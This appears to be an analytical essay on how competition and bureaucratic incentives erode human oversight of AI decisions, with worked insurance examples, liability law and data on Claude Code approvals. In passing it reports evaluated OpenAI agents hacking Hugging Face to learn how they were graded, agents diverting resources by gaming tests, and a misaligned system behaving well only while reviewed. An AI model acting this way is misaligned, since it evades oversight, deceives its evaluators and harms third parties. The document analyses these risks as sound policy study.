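# Market competition versus state hierarchy as pressures to remove human oversight of AI

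## Human oversight of AI decisions and the ways it is removed

Human oversight of an AI system is a person's ability to see what the system is doing or deciding, judge it, and stop or reverse it. Banks, hospitals, welfare offices, police forces and software companies use AI systems to make or propose decisions that their employees used to make alone, and most rules for such systems rely on a person to check the result. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee the systems the Act classes as high-risk.

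A firm is under market pressure to remove human review when doing so could bring it profit, growth or survival. Officials in a bureaucracy are under hierarchical pressure when what their superiors reward and penalise gives them reason to remove review or stop exercising it. Comparing the two pressures requires a careful definition of human review, because an organisation can lose the check while the reviewer keeps the same job.

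### Where the person stands

Take a welfare office that handles claims for housing benefit. An AI system reads each claim, compares it with the claimant's records and proposes to grant or refuse it. A person can stand in one of three positions:

- In the loop, a caseworker approves each decision. Nobody receives money or a refusal until she has signed.
- On the loop, the system issues decisions by itself while the caseworker watches a screen and can step in to halt one.
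- Over the loop, a manager sets goals and limits, say a maximum rate of wrongful refusals, and checks the overall results every month without opening individual claims.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The process produces nothing unless the person in the loop acts, whereas the person on the loop can redirect a process that runs without them. By this distinction, a caseworker who has a day to veto each refusal is on the loop, because the refusal goes out if she does nothing. If the office needs her signature, she is in the loop, however little she reads. Baum and Laux treat the manager's position as a kind of switch that acts on the process rather than on any single decision. They also note that one person can hold several positions at once. The driver of a partly automated car may have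 to confirm each lane change and be able to override the route, but can influence emergency braking only through settings chosen beforehand, because the braking happens too fast.

The word "loop" comes from the control of machines. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces it to early diagrams in which a circuit of sensing and acting runs through a human operator. The paper argues that systems for making decisions about people have no such circuit, because outcomes do not routinely get back to where the information came from. For example, a caseworker seldom learns what happened to a family she refused.

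Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe human approval of every decision as the strongest control but also the slowest, and one that turns into rubber-stamping when volume rises. Watching for exceptions depends on vigilance, which fades. Checking totals works at any scale but is slow to reveal harm to an individual. They recommend mixing the three forms of oversight according to the stakes.

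That advice matters most for AI agents, which carry out many steps, such as using tools or accounts, without instructions for each one. Nobody can approve every step of a long task and still save time. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of automated workflows for programming agents and found human approval in 36% of them, mostly where an action was destructive, touched live systems, moved money or reached outside the organisation. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) likewise advises organisations to require approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps, and to audit regularly whether the approvers are still effective.

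### Four ways oversight goes

The simplest way to remove oversight is to abolish the reviewer's post. A welfare office, for example, might dismiss its caseworkers or move them elsewhere and let the system's decisions stand. Outsiders can usually find this out from staffing figures, a trade union, or claimants who ask for a person and cannot get one.

An office can also keep its human reviewer but assign that person more cases. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender whose agent proposes about 300 account freezes and other measures a day to a single human reviewer. Over an eight-hour day without a break, that leaves 96 seconds for each. Sometimes people choose to oversee more work at once. An engineer whom the AI company Anthropic interviewed for *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions of its programming agent side by side and checks in when he needs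 to. He used to approve the agent's work and now mostly watches, but he goes back to reviewing each item when the work affects other teams.

In another case, the reviewer keeps the same caseload on paper and remains formally responsible for each decision, but in practice approves whatever the system proposes. This is nominal oversight. Effective oversight requires a reviewer with the time, knowledge and authority to catch and change a wrong decision, so having a person in the process is not enough. Baum and Laux note that a person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging any, is in the loop without providing any oversight.

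Finally, the office can move review from before the decision to after it. The system refuses the claim, and a person looks at it only if the claimant appeals or an auditor happens to select the file. Baum and Laux distinguish the two by whether someone can intervene before the decision takes effect, so an office that holds a week's refusals and releases them after a check still reviews beforehand. Once the refusal has gone out, a correction may come too late for a tenant who has lost the flat. Appeals are also a poor guide to how many decisions were wrong because, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) observes, people may not know the procedure or may fear that complaining will count against them.

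One of these changes tends to lead to another. A reviewer with 300 files a day will probably end up confirming every AI decision, and a manager who notices this can argue for abolishing the reviewer's job.

### Why nominal oversight is hard to see

Of the four, nominal oversight leaves the least trace, because the file shows the same name, time and approval as it would after a careful reading. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how reviewers with more work than they can handle keep approving and reporting the same throughput, so that from outside the institution appears to work. Some approve in batches, and others judge by the applicant's affiliation or reputation. The resulting harm is an externality, since it falls on the people hurt by undetected errors rather than on the organisation that made the decision.

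Approval rates reveal little about whether a human is really checking an AI system's decisions. Suppose the system is right about 97 claims in 100. A caseworker who judges every proposal correctly approves 97, and one who reads nothing approves 100. An outsider sees a very high rate either way and cannot tell what it should have been without knowing which proposals were wrong, which is what the caseworker was supposed to find out. A high correction rate doesn't prove much either, because a reviewer can correct often and badly. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns of this and recommends combining such figures with the time reviewers spend, their reasons and a close reading of sample cases. A more direct test is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches, one of the measures that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose in *AI Agents Push Humans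 Out of the Loop*, but an outsider can rarely run it.

The law can give organisations a reason to keep the appearance of human oversight. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux argue that a perfunctory signature can be enough to satisfy this wording, while the AI Act's demand for effective oversight is harder to meet. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the result "fictional human oversight" and treats it as a failure of the organisation more than of the reviewer. The reviewer may still be held responsible. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

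### Why people review AI badly even when nobody wants them gone

Reviewers also fail in organisations that want them to succeed. Mitchell and colleagues bring together research on this from aviation, medicine and software. Three of the weaknesses they discuss recur wherever people check machines.

Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97% of its requests for permission to act. They objected more often when the agent showed them a whole plan, rejecting 39%. Anthropic then hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%)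 refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a working product would get wrong, and no patient depended on the answers, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary practice. Still, the finding that experts are susceptible seems well supported. Physicians in another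 experiment did about as badly with wrong advice when they thought it came from a human expert, which suggests that part of the problem is deference to advice in general.

Loss of skill is the least settled of the three. Nineteen Polish endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI detection and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez regards the fall as an early signal, because changes in patients or season could also explain it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period with such a tool. After its removal, they found no significant change from the starting point among either novices or veterans. The group was small, some novices did few procedures in the last phase, and they measured detection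 of polyps of at least five millimetres instead, so neither study refutes the other. The claim by Mitchell and colleagues that "oversight degrades the overseer" goes further than the colonoscopy evidence. Their argument also covers more than lost technique: they argue that a person who only watches loses track of the situation and then has to take over just when it has become difficult. They add that developers who train agents on users' approvals may unintentionally reward plans that are easy to skim.

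Reviewers can miss errors without any market or hierarchical pressure, so a low catch rate is not evidence of either. Pressure shows in how the organisation responds to the weakness. An office that learns its caseworkers stop reading after fifty files can cap the day's work at fifty, or it can knowingly tire them by setting a quota of 300 and marking down anyone who falls behind.

### When less review does no harm

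Removing a human reviewer is not always a loss, because reviewers take time and add errors of their own. Darapaneni and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people made pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. Seeing the score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

The best evidence that people can safely do less of the work comes from medicine. A Swedish trial, which Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, as is standard. With AI support, reading work fell by 44% and detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common. Radiologists still read mammograms, though, and remained responsible for the final decision.

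Since August 2026, Anthropic has replaced user approval with an automated check for most steps, by default, in new sessions on most of its subscription plans. In the company's study, the check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 13.6% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and so has a commercial interest in the result. The testers also worked in a mock environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Still, the gap is large enough that some of it would very likely remain. The study measures how well people and the automated check catch dangerous commands, but not whether a person can still see and stop the system, which matters most with a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

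### Two contrasts

People who argue about whether companies or governments will drop human checks first often have a particular company and government in mind, such as an American software firm and a Chinese police ministry. These differ in two ways, because one is a firm in a democracy and the other is a state agency in an autocracy, a state whose rulers cannot lose power through free elections and do not answer to independent courts or press. If they treat oversight differently, either difference could be the reason. Separating the two differences gives four cases to compare, with firms and state agencies each in democracies and autocracies.

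| | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Anthropic, in the United States, replaces the user's approval of each action with an automated check by default | Food-delivery platforms in China use software to assign orders and set couriers' deadlines |
| State agency | Ration shops in India deny subsidised food when a biometric check fails | Police in Xinjiang, China, investigate people whom a surveillance data platform has flagged |

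The Indian case shows that a democracy's agencies can leave a vital decision without human oversight. The shops check customers against Aadhaar, the national identity system, and Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that no identifiable person was responsible in practice when the system turned someone away.

The distinction between firms and state agencies is less sharp than it looks in the table. Firms are hierarchies too. A claims handler at a private insurer has a manager, a target and a career to protect, and may approve the system's refusals for the same reasons as a civil servant, even though the target exists because the insurer wants to beat its rivals. State agencies can also face pressure to cut costs. A benefits office that loses a third of its caseworkers to budget cuts and passes their files to an AI system is doing roughly what the insurer does when it reduces spending. This can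 happen without any minister asking for fewer human checks.

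## Why profit and competition push firms to drop human review

An insurer can replace its claims reviewers with an AI system without anyone there disliking oversight. Its managers only need to find that the reviewers cost more than they save the company. Four premises lead to the conclusion that competing firms will keep finding this, even where the public would be better off with the reviewers in place:

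1. Review costs money and time, and makes up a larger share of the cost of a decision as AI gets cheaper and faster.
2. The firm bears only part of the loss from the errors a reviewer would catch. The rest is an external cost, which falls on other people.
3. Firms that drop review grow faster than firms that keep it, or their rivals copy them.
4. No rule or liability binds all the firms alike.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies have served people largely because they depended on people's work. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that hand decisions to AI, potentially until they cannot compete at all. Dan Hendrycks reaches a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection needs only variation, copying and differences in success, so if handing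 decisions to AI makes firms more successful, the practice will spread even if most managers dislike it. Both works argue from general principles and offer little data on firms, so their conclusions depend on whether their premises are true.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an insurer's AI system settles claims and gets 1% of them wrong. A human reviewer catches half of the errors and costs $3 a claim, for about five minutes of work. Each uncaught error costs the insurer $200 in complaints and lost customers, and costs other people $800, for example because a claimant can't repair the car she drives to work.

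Over 1,000 claims, the insurer pays its reviewers $3,000. They catch five of the ten errors, which saves the insurer $1,000 and other people $4,000. The insurer therefore drops review, which leaves it $2,000 better off and society as a whole $2,000 worse off.

Now suppose the AI improves until it gets only 0.1% of claims wrong.

| Invented figures, per claim | AI wrong in 1% of claims | AI wrong in 0.1% of claims |
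|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Loss that review prevents for the insurer | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Loss that review prevents for other people | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| Insurer's result from dropping review | $2.00 gain | $2.90 gain |
| Society's result from dropping review | $2.00 loss | $2.50 gain |

With the better AI, dropping review looks right for everyone. Review is worthwhile when the error rate, multiplied by the share of errors caught and the loss per error, exceeds the cost of review. The insurer benefits from review while the AI gets more than 3% of claims wrong, and society benefits while it gets more than 0.6% wrong. As the AI improves, the insurer lets its reviewers go at 3%, so private and public interests conflict only while the error rate is between 0.6% and 3%.

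The width of that stretch depends on what share of errors the reviewers catch. If they caught only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, review would save society $1.36 a claim at the 1% error rate, less than the $3 it costs. An insurer that sets quotas so high that its reviewers stop reading the claims can truthfully report that they add little.

### What the sum leaves out

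The example assumes that every error costs the same. Suppose instead that one in 10,000 of the better AI's errors causes a disaster costing $100 million. At its 0.1% error rate, that is one disaster in ten million claims, which adds $10 to the expected loss on each claim. A reviewer who catches half of these disasters saves society $5 a claim on top of the earlier 50 cents, so review is again worth its $3 cost. But an insurer with assets of $20 million cannot lose more than it owns. Review saves it only about $1.10 a claim, so it still drops the reviewers. If it handles a million claims a year, it can easily go five years without a disaster, and its records will seem to confirm the decision.

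Someone who thinks such disasters are ten times rarer will reach the opposite conclusion for society, and nobody has good data on their frequency. Much of the disagreement about human review of capable AI systems is about how often these disasters would happen.

The example also treats errors as separate events. A hundred human claims handlers make scattered mistakes, but an AI system tends to make the same mistake in every similar case, and rivals that bought the same system make it on the same day. One claimant refused in error can appeal, but if 50,000 are refused in error in the same week, the appeals office can't cope, and each of them is worse off than the $800 figure implies.

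Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models a whole economy with this kind of shared risk. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to a task their owners never authorised, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. As agents divert more capacity across the economy, a common loss that destroys part of every firm's output becomes more likely. Each firm is too small to affect that probability, so it ignores its own contribution. The risk also reinforces itself, because a higher chance of loss reduces an agent's expected reward from useful work more than its reward from diversion, so agents divert more. The same economy can settle into a state with either little diversion or a lot.

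Finally, the example assumes that the AI's error rate is the same with or without review. Suppose the insurer measured the 0.1% rate while its reviewers were working, but the system behaves well only when checked, and the rate rises to 1% after they leave. Society then loses $10 a claim without review, compared with $3.50 with it, including the reviewers' pay. The insurer loses $2.00 without review and $3.10 with it, so it would drop the reviewers even if it knew the error rate would rise. In practice it probably wouldn't know, because it measured the rate only while the reviewers were there.

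The economics of review matter for misaligned AI mainly because a system that pursues its own aims may have reason to wait until review ends before acting on them. Ordinary faults, by contrast, appear at the same rate whether or not a person is looking. If a system is waiting, the value of review lies mostly in the behavior it deters, which a count of caught errors does not measure.

### Whether review has to stay expensive

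Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the costs of automating and verifying each task. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and stored knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it equals the reviewer's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the work was right, divided by the reviewer's experience. Cheaper computing has little effect on any of these three factors. They argue that this helps explain why people first took up AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. The quality of pension advice, by contrast, may not be clear for decades. Where a task is cheap to automate and too expensive to verify, they expect firms to let AI do it unchecked.

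If the insurer's AI costs $1 a claim, the $3 human review makes up three quarters of the total. If the AI costs one cent, review makes up more than 99%, so a manager can save almost nothing except by cutting review. Review also limits speed. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each claim finishes 96 in an eight-hour day, so a company that wants to settle ten times as many claims needs ten times as many reviewers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years to train and cannot be copied as software can.

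It also costs more to keep a reviewer attentive as the AI improves. Extending a result by Bastani and Cachon (2025) about paying people for accurate work, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the necessary pay grows without limit under any scheme based only on the accuracy of the finished work. Suppose reading a claim carefully costs the reviewer $1 worth of effort, and the insurer pays a bonus for each correct decision. If the AI errs in 1% of cases and a careful reviewer catches half of those errors, careful reading changes the outcome in one case out of 200, so the bonus must reach $200 per correct decision to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI errs in 0.1% of cases, the bonus must reach $2,000.

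Yin and colleagues also propose keeping reviewers attentive by planting known errors and paying a bonus only for catching those. If 5% of claims contain a planted error and each catch earns $40, care is worth $1 a claim to the reviewer however accurate the AI becomes. They designed the scheme for data labelers, not claims handlers, and it works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones. If it carries over to claims handling, insurers could afford attentive review, at roughly an extra dollar a claim. But the insurer in the example already loses money on review, and more attentive reviewers would mostly benefit other people.

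Keeping reviewers skilled may add to the expense of human review. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people as learning from cases where the AI fails and losing skill on cases where they rely on it. To keep their skill constant, they must work a share of cases themselves equal to *g* / (*fp* + *g*), where *p* is the AI's failure rate, *f* the speed of learning and *g* the speed of forgetting. If people learn and forget equally fast, they must work 91% of cases themselves when the AI fails in 10% of cases, and 99% when it fails in 1%. The paper concludes that a radiology department's doctors would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the AI, which would remove most of the reason for buying it. The result depends on the assumption that checking a correct answer teaches people less than diagnosing a failure. That is plausible, but the mixed findings on colonoscopy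 give little reason to trust the exact shares.

A sensible firm would review only some cases, not every case as assumed so far. Suppose the insurer has software that picks out the riskiest 10% of claims, and that these contain 80% of the errors. The AI is then wrong in 8% of the selected claims. Reviewing one of them saves the insurer $8 and costs $3, so it keeps reviewers for those. Among the remaining claims the error rate is about 0.2%, and reviewing one would save society only $1.11, less than the $3 it costs. Reviewing only the selected claims is now best for both the insurer and the public, and it takes a tenth of the original staff. Those reviewers would also find an error in about one file out of twelve, which should make it easier to stay alert.

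Having software select which cases people review is the best reply to the argument that review is too costly, and many firms already do something similar by requiring approval only for destructive or irreversible steps. Its value depends on how well the software sorts. If the selected tenth contains only 20% of the errors, reviewing a selected claim saves the insurer $2 and society $10, and the insurer drops review again. Sorting is likely to work well for errors that resemble past ones. It will do worse with new kinds of failure, and worse still with a system that has some reason to make a harmful action look routine.

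### How much of the loss falls on the firm

The split of $200 and $800 is an assumption, and for some errors a firm bears nearly all of the loss. A bank that wrongly grants a loan loses its own money, but when it wrongly refuses one, it loses a little interest while the applicant may lose a house. The bank would probably keep people checking large approvals and let software issue the refusals, and a count of its reviewers would not show which decisions they check.

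According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms have least reason to prevent harm when it is spread over many people, arrives late, or is hard to trace to its source. Catalini and colleagues express the same idea as a budget choice, in which a firm sets its verification spending to minimize the total of that spending and what it pays for unverified failures. If failures cost the firm almost nothing, it spends as little on verification as it can get away with. It spends more when failures cost it more, or when it deploys more agents and so more can go wrong, and it spends less when the AI is better behaved.

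In Pinter's model, market prices can also discourage AI agents from diverting capacity away from useful work, even without a reviewer. An agent that diverts capacity leaves its firm with less useful AI work, so the firm wants fewer employees. If all agents do this, wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives an agent that cares at least somewhat about its firm's profit more reason to do that work. The model also lets owners pay for verification, and they do not necessarily buy too little of it. If every firm verified more, wages would rise and useful AI work would become less profitable, which would remove some of the benefit. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can still make people better off.

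The result is a reason not to assume that more checking is always better. Its relevance to actual firms depends on the agents caring about profit, which a misaligned AI might not do. To gauge the scale, Pinter asked AI models for plausible values, and all twelve central estimates implied a single outcome with fairly low diversion. These estimates are informed guesses by the kind of system under study, and Pinter presents them as exploratory.

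### Whether firms that keep review lose

Saving $2 a claim matters a great deal to a company that handles claims for other insurers at $5 each. A rival that saved $2 could cut its price by a fifth and still earn more per claim. For a bank that earns thousands of dollars on a mortgage, $2 is too little to win or lose a customer. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues is therefore strongest for cheap decisions made in large numbers. They add that employing people involves taxes, safety standards and minimum wages that have few equivalents for AI, which widens the cost gap for reasons unrelated to how well either does the work.

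Some customers will pay extra for human review. Catalini and colleagues expect a growing market in guaranteed results, where a firm promises to pay if its AI gets something wrong and employs experts to keep those payments down. In such a market, review is part of what the firm sells. A guarantee is also easier for customers to check than a promise of human review, because they can see whether the firm pays but can't easily tell careful review from a signature on every file.

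Competition discourages errors only when they hurt the buyer. A company that buys AI-drafted contracts wants them to be right. But a landlord who buys a tenant-screening service wants to avoid bad tenants, and may hardly notice when the service wrongly rejects good ones. The rejected applicants can't take their business elsewhere because they aren't the service's customers.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the broadest case against the idea that careless firms win. They expect market forces to shift more and more human work into specifying what AI should do and supervising it, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their best evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry. Cruise expanded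 more aggressively, had worse safety results, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, and two features of the industry favour careful companies. When a car hits someone, it is clear whose car it was. Regulators also intervene, and Cruise fell behind partly because one took away its licence, not only because customers punished carelessness. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where companies have arguably neglected safety and TikTok's success pushed rivals towards feeds that rely more on recommendation algorithms. They attribute the difference largely to how hard it is to trace a harm to a product. By their account, whether markets protect oversight depends on who can see the harm and penalise the firm for it. Insurance claims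 and loan refusals are closer to the social media case, because the person harmed often can't tell that the decision was wrong.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since revised part of their view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they were "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions. In the incident they discuss most, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the incident, which means that a leading developer had failed to use them. The incident also fits the premise about external costs, because the harm fell on another company.

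They still hold the larger claim. The agents' behaviour came to light while it was still far from causing serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely, as one would expect if reputation works as a check. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes more of the original essay, rejecting its claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that firms can rely on controlling AI systems without aligning their aims with people's. If AI spreads quickly, firms will have fewer chances to learn from small failures before large ones occur.

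### Rules and liability that reach every firm

If the law required every insurer to review claims at $3 each, prices might rise by up to $3, but no company would lose ground to another by complying. Narayanan and Kapoor describe American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats and mines, among other historical examples, where companies raced to the bottom on safety because other people bore the cost. They argue that such a race ends once regulation makes companies bear it.

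Liability can do the same without prescribing review, but it has to be heavy. In the worked example, where the AI is wrong in 1% of claims, the insurer keeps its reviewers only if it bears at least $600 of the $1,000 that each uncaught error costs. It already bears $200, and it would keep them if courts made it pay the other $800 every time. If only one victim in three sues and wins, its expected loss per error is about $467. Review then saves it $2.33 a claim, which is less than review costs, so it drops the reviewers. The share who sue and win is probably below one in three, because many people never find out that a decision about them was wrong.

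Current law closes some of the gap. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving negligence. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss, which is what most wrongful refusals of a loan or an insurance claim cause. In October 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused a loss. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI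 developers under a federal product liability law.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken these incentives. An insurer that offers a lower premium to firms with working human review gives them a reason to keep it, and *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) considers how insurers might certify that a firm has kept people able to do the work without AI. Charging every firm the same premium weakens that reason, since the insurer pays for errors whether or not the firm tries to prevent them. Insurers may also refuse the risk. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. A firm with such a clause bears the whole loss itself, which should make a large company more careful. A small company has less reason to worry about losses beyond the point where it would go bankrupt.

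Better enforcement of liability also would not guarantee human review, because liability gives firms a reason to make fewer errors, and people are only one way of doing that. The legal paper *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that boards and other forms of human oversight will last as long as people remain at least competitive at the tasks involved, including monitoring, and will otherwise eventually erode. Once an automated check catches more errors than a person at a lower price, a firm that pays for every dollar of harm will choose the automated check. That is often the right choice, but the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. Catalini and colleagues warn that firms may then see the measured share of verified work rise while the real quality of control falls.

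Only a rule that requires human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, directly protects a person's ability to stop the system, but firms can comply with nominal oversight. Such a rule and liability each cover some of what the other misses, because liability rewards results and the rule rewards having a person present. People also disagree about how far governments should go. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 follow-up, opposes far-reaching powers such as restricting what companies may release, and prefers measures that make society more resilient when something goes wrong.

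### Whether a monopolist would keep its reviewers

In the worked example, the insurer gains $2 a claim by dropping review whether it has twenty competitors or none. A monopolist that wanted the most profit and paid only part of the cost would therefore drop it too.

Competition limits managers' choice over whether to keep human reviewers. A monopolist with comfortable profits can keep them because its owners value them, or because nobody has got round to cutting the budget. A firm with thin margins and rivals with lower costs may have to cut them to survive. But the monopolist's reviewers still depend on its owners' goodwill, which can last for decades or end with a change of chief executive.

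The second factor is how much of the harm comes back to the firm. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) studies a related problem in a model of firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm saves on wages, but together the firms reduce the spending they all depend on. Competing firms automate too much because each ignores the damage to the others. This effect vanishes under monopoly, because the monopolist bears all the lost sales itself. The paper therefore predicts that the problem will be worst in fragmented industries with very capable AI, and less severe among dominant technology firms.

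Reviewing decisions is different, because much of the harm falls on people outside the industry. But suppose $500 of the $800 is lost trust in insurance, which leads people to buy less of it. A monopolist bears all $500, so an uncaught error costs it $700. Review saves it $3.50 a claim, more than review costs, so it keeps its reviewers. With ten equal firms, each bears only $50 of the $500, so review saves each firm $1.25 a claim and all ten drop review. Under the original figures, where a firm bears none of the $800, the monopolist and the ten competitors all drop review.

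Breaking up a dominant firm could weaken human oversight of AI where a scandal at one company hurts the whole industry. It could strengthen oversight where customers can see the quality of review and would leave a careless company if they had an alternative, which a monopolist's customers lack.

### Races between AI developers

The best-known model of competitive pressure on safety covers the developers of AI, not the firms that use it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The more care the winner took, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Each team prefers winning to losing, and the more hostile the teams are, the more each minds a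 rival's safe victory.

Teams in this model skimp on safety even though a disaster would ruin them too. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when skill matters less than willingness to take risks. Information about rivals' progress can also increase it, because a team that knows exactly how far ahead its rivals are knows how much care it must give up to catch them, while a team that is unsure has less reason to cut safety.

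Catalini and colleagues describe a contest between countries in similar terms. In their model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If care slows the growth of capability, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each is more secure if it doesn't pause to be careful, whatever its rival does, so both take less care than they would choose together and end up worse off. The paper applies the same reasoning to rival AI laboratories.

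The insurer's situation only partly resembles these races. An insurer that drops review does not expect to suffer the harm its claimants do, so it can be tempted to drop review even without a rival. No single prize goes to whoever finishes first, and an insurer that sees its complaints rise can hire reviewers again the next year. Knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous, but knowing which insurers really review their decisions would let customers reward them.

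The race model fits better inside AI laboratories, where developers choose how long to test a system before release and how closely to watch it during testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being evaluated, and neither the company's customers nor its competitors could see how well it was supervising them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their original essay paid too little attention to testing before release. They now want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, because they think techniques for controlling agents already exist but the companies are not organised to make sure they are used.

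## What firms have done with approval steps and review staff

The invented insurer dropped its reviewers because they cost $3 a claim and saved it $1. Real companies almost never publish such figures, so outsiders have to infer the motive from what changed, when, and what managers said at the time. Competition may be the cause, but a company may also cut review to save money regardless of what its rivals do, or its staff may stop checking because the AI has usually been right. Software companies offer the best evidence, since their systems log nearly every approval.

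### Programmers who stop approving each step

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often they did so, based on users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops.

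Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval, together with the rise in interruptions, as a move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. The rise in automatic approval alone would look like a loss of control. New users see each action beforehand and can refuse it, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong.

The figures fit that reading but don't establish it. Both are averages over everyone at a given level of experience, so they would look the same if nobody watched the automatic sessions while users in the other sessions interrupted much more. Interruptions are also weak evidence of whether users catch dangerous actions, because someone can steer an agent well by interrupting it and still miss a command that deletes a database. When the researchers had Claude sort the reasons for a large sample of interruptions,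 the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The experienced users may also have trusted the agent more from the start. To reach 750 sessions between late September and the study's publication in February, a person had to start about five a day, and people that enthusiastic may always have been more trusting. In that case, part of the rise from 20% to 40% reflects who kept using the product.

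Ordinary trust probably explains some of the change. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks, as graded by Claude, doubled. Tedium explains some of it too. Anthropic later reported that by June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts off, and 62% of users had at some point either started a session that way or clicked "don't ask again" for operating system commands. Many users had thus given up some or all approval steps before the company made its automated check the default. The payroll company Gusto adopted the check because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers towards no check at all.

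For those engineers, the automated check added a kind of oversight, though not human oversight. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% where the automated check was used. The comparison can't show that the check caused the difference, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the sessions, and the data covers only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data.

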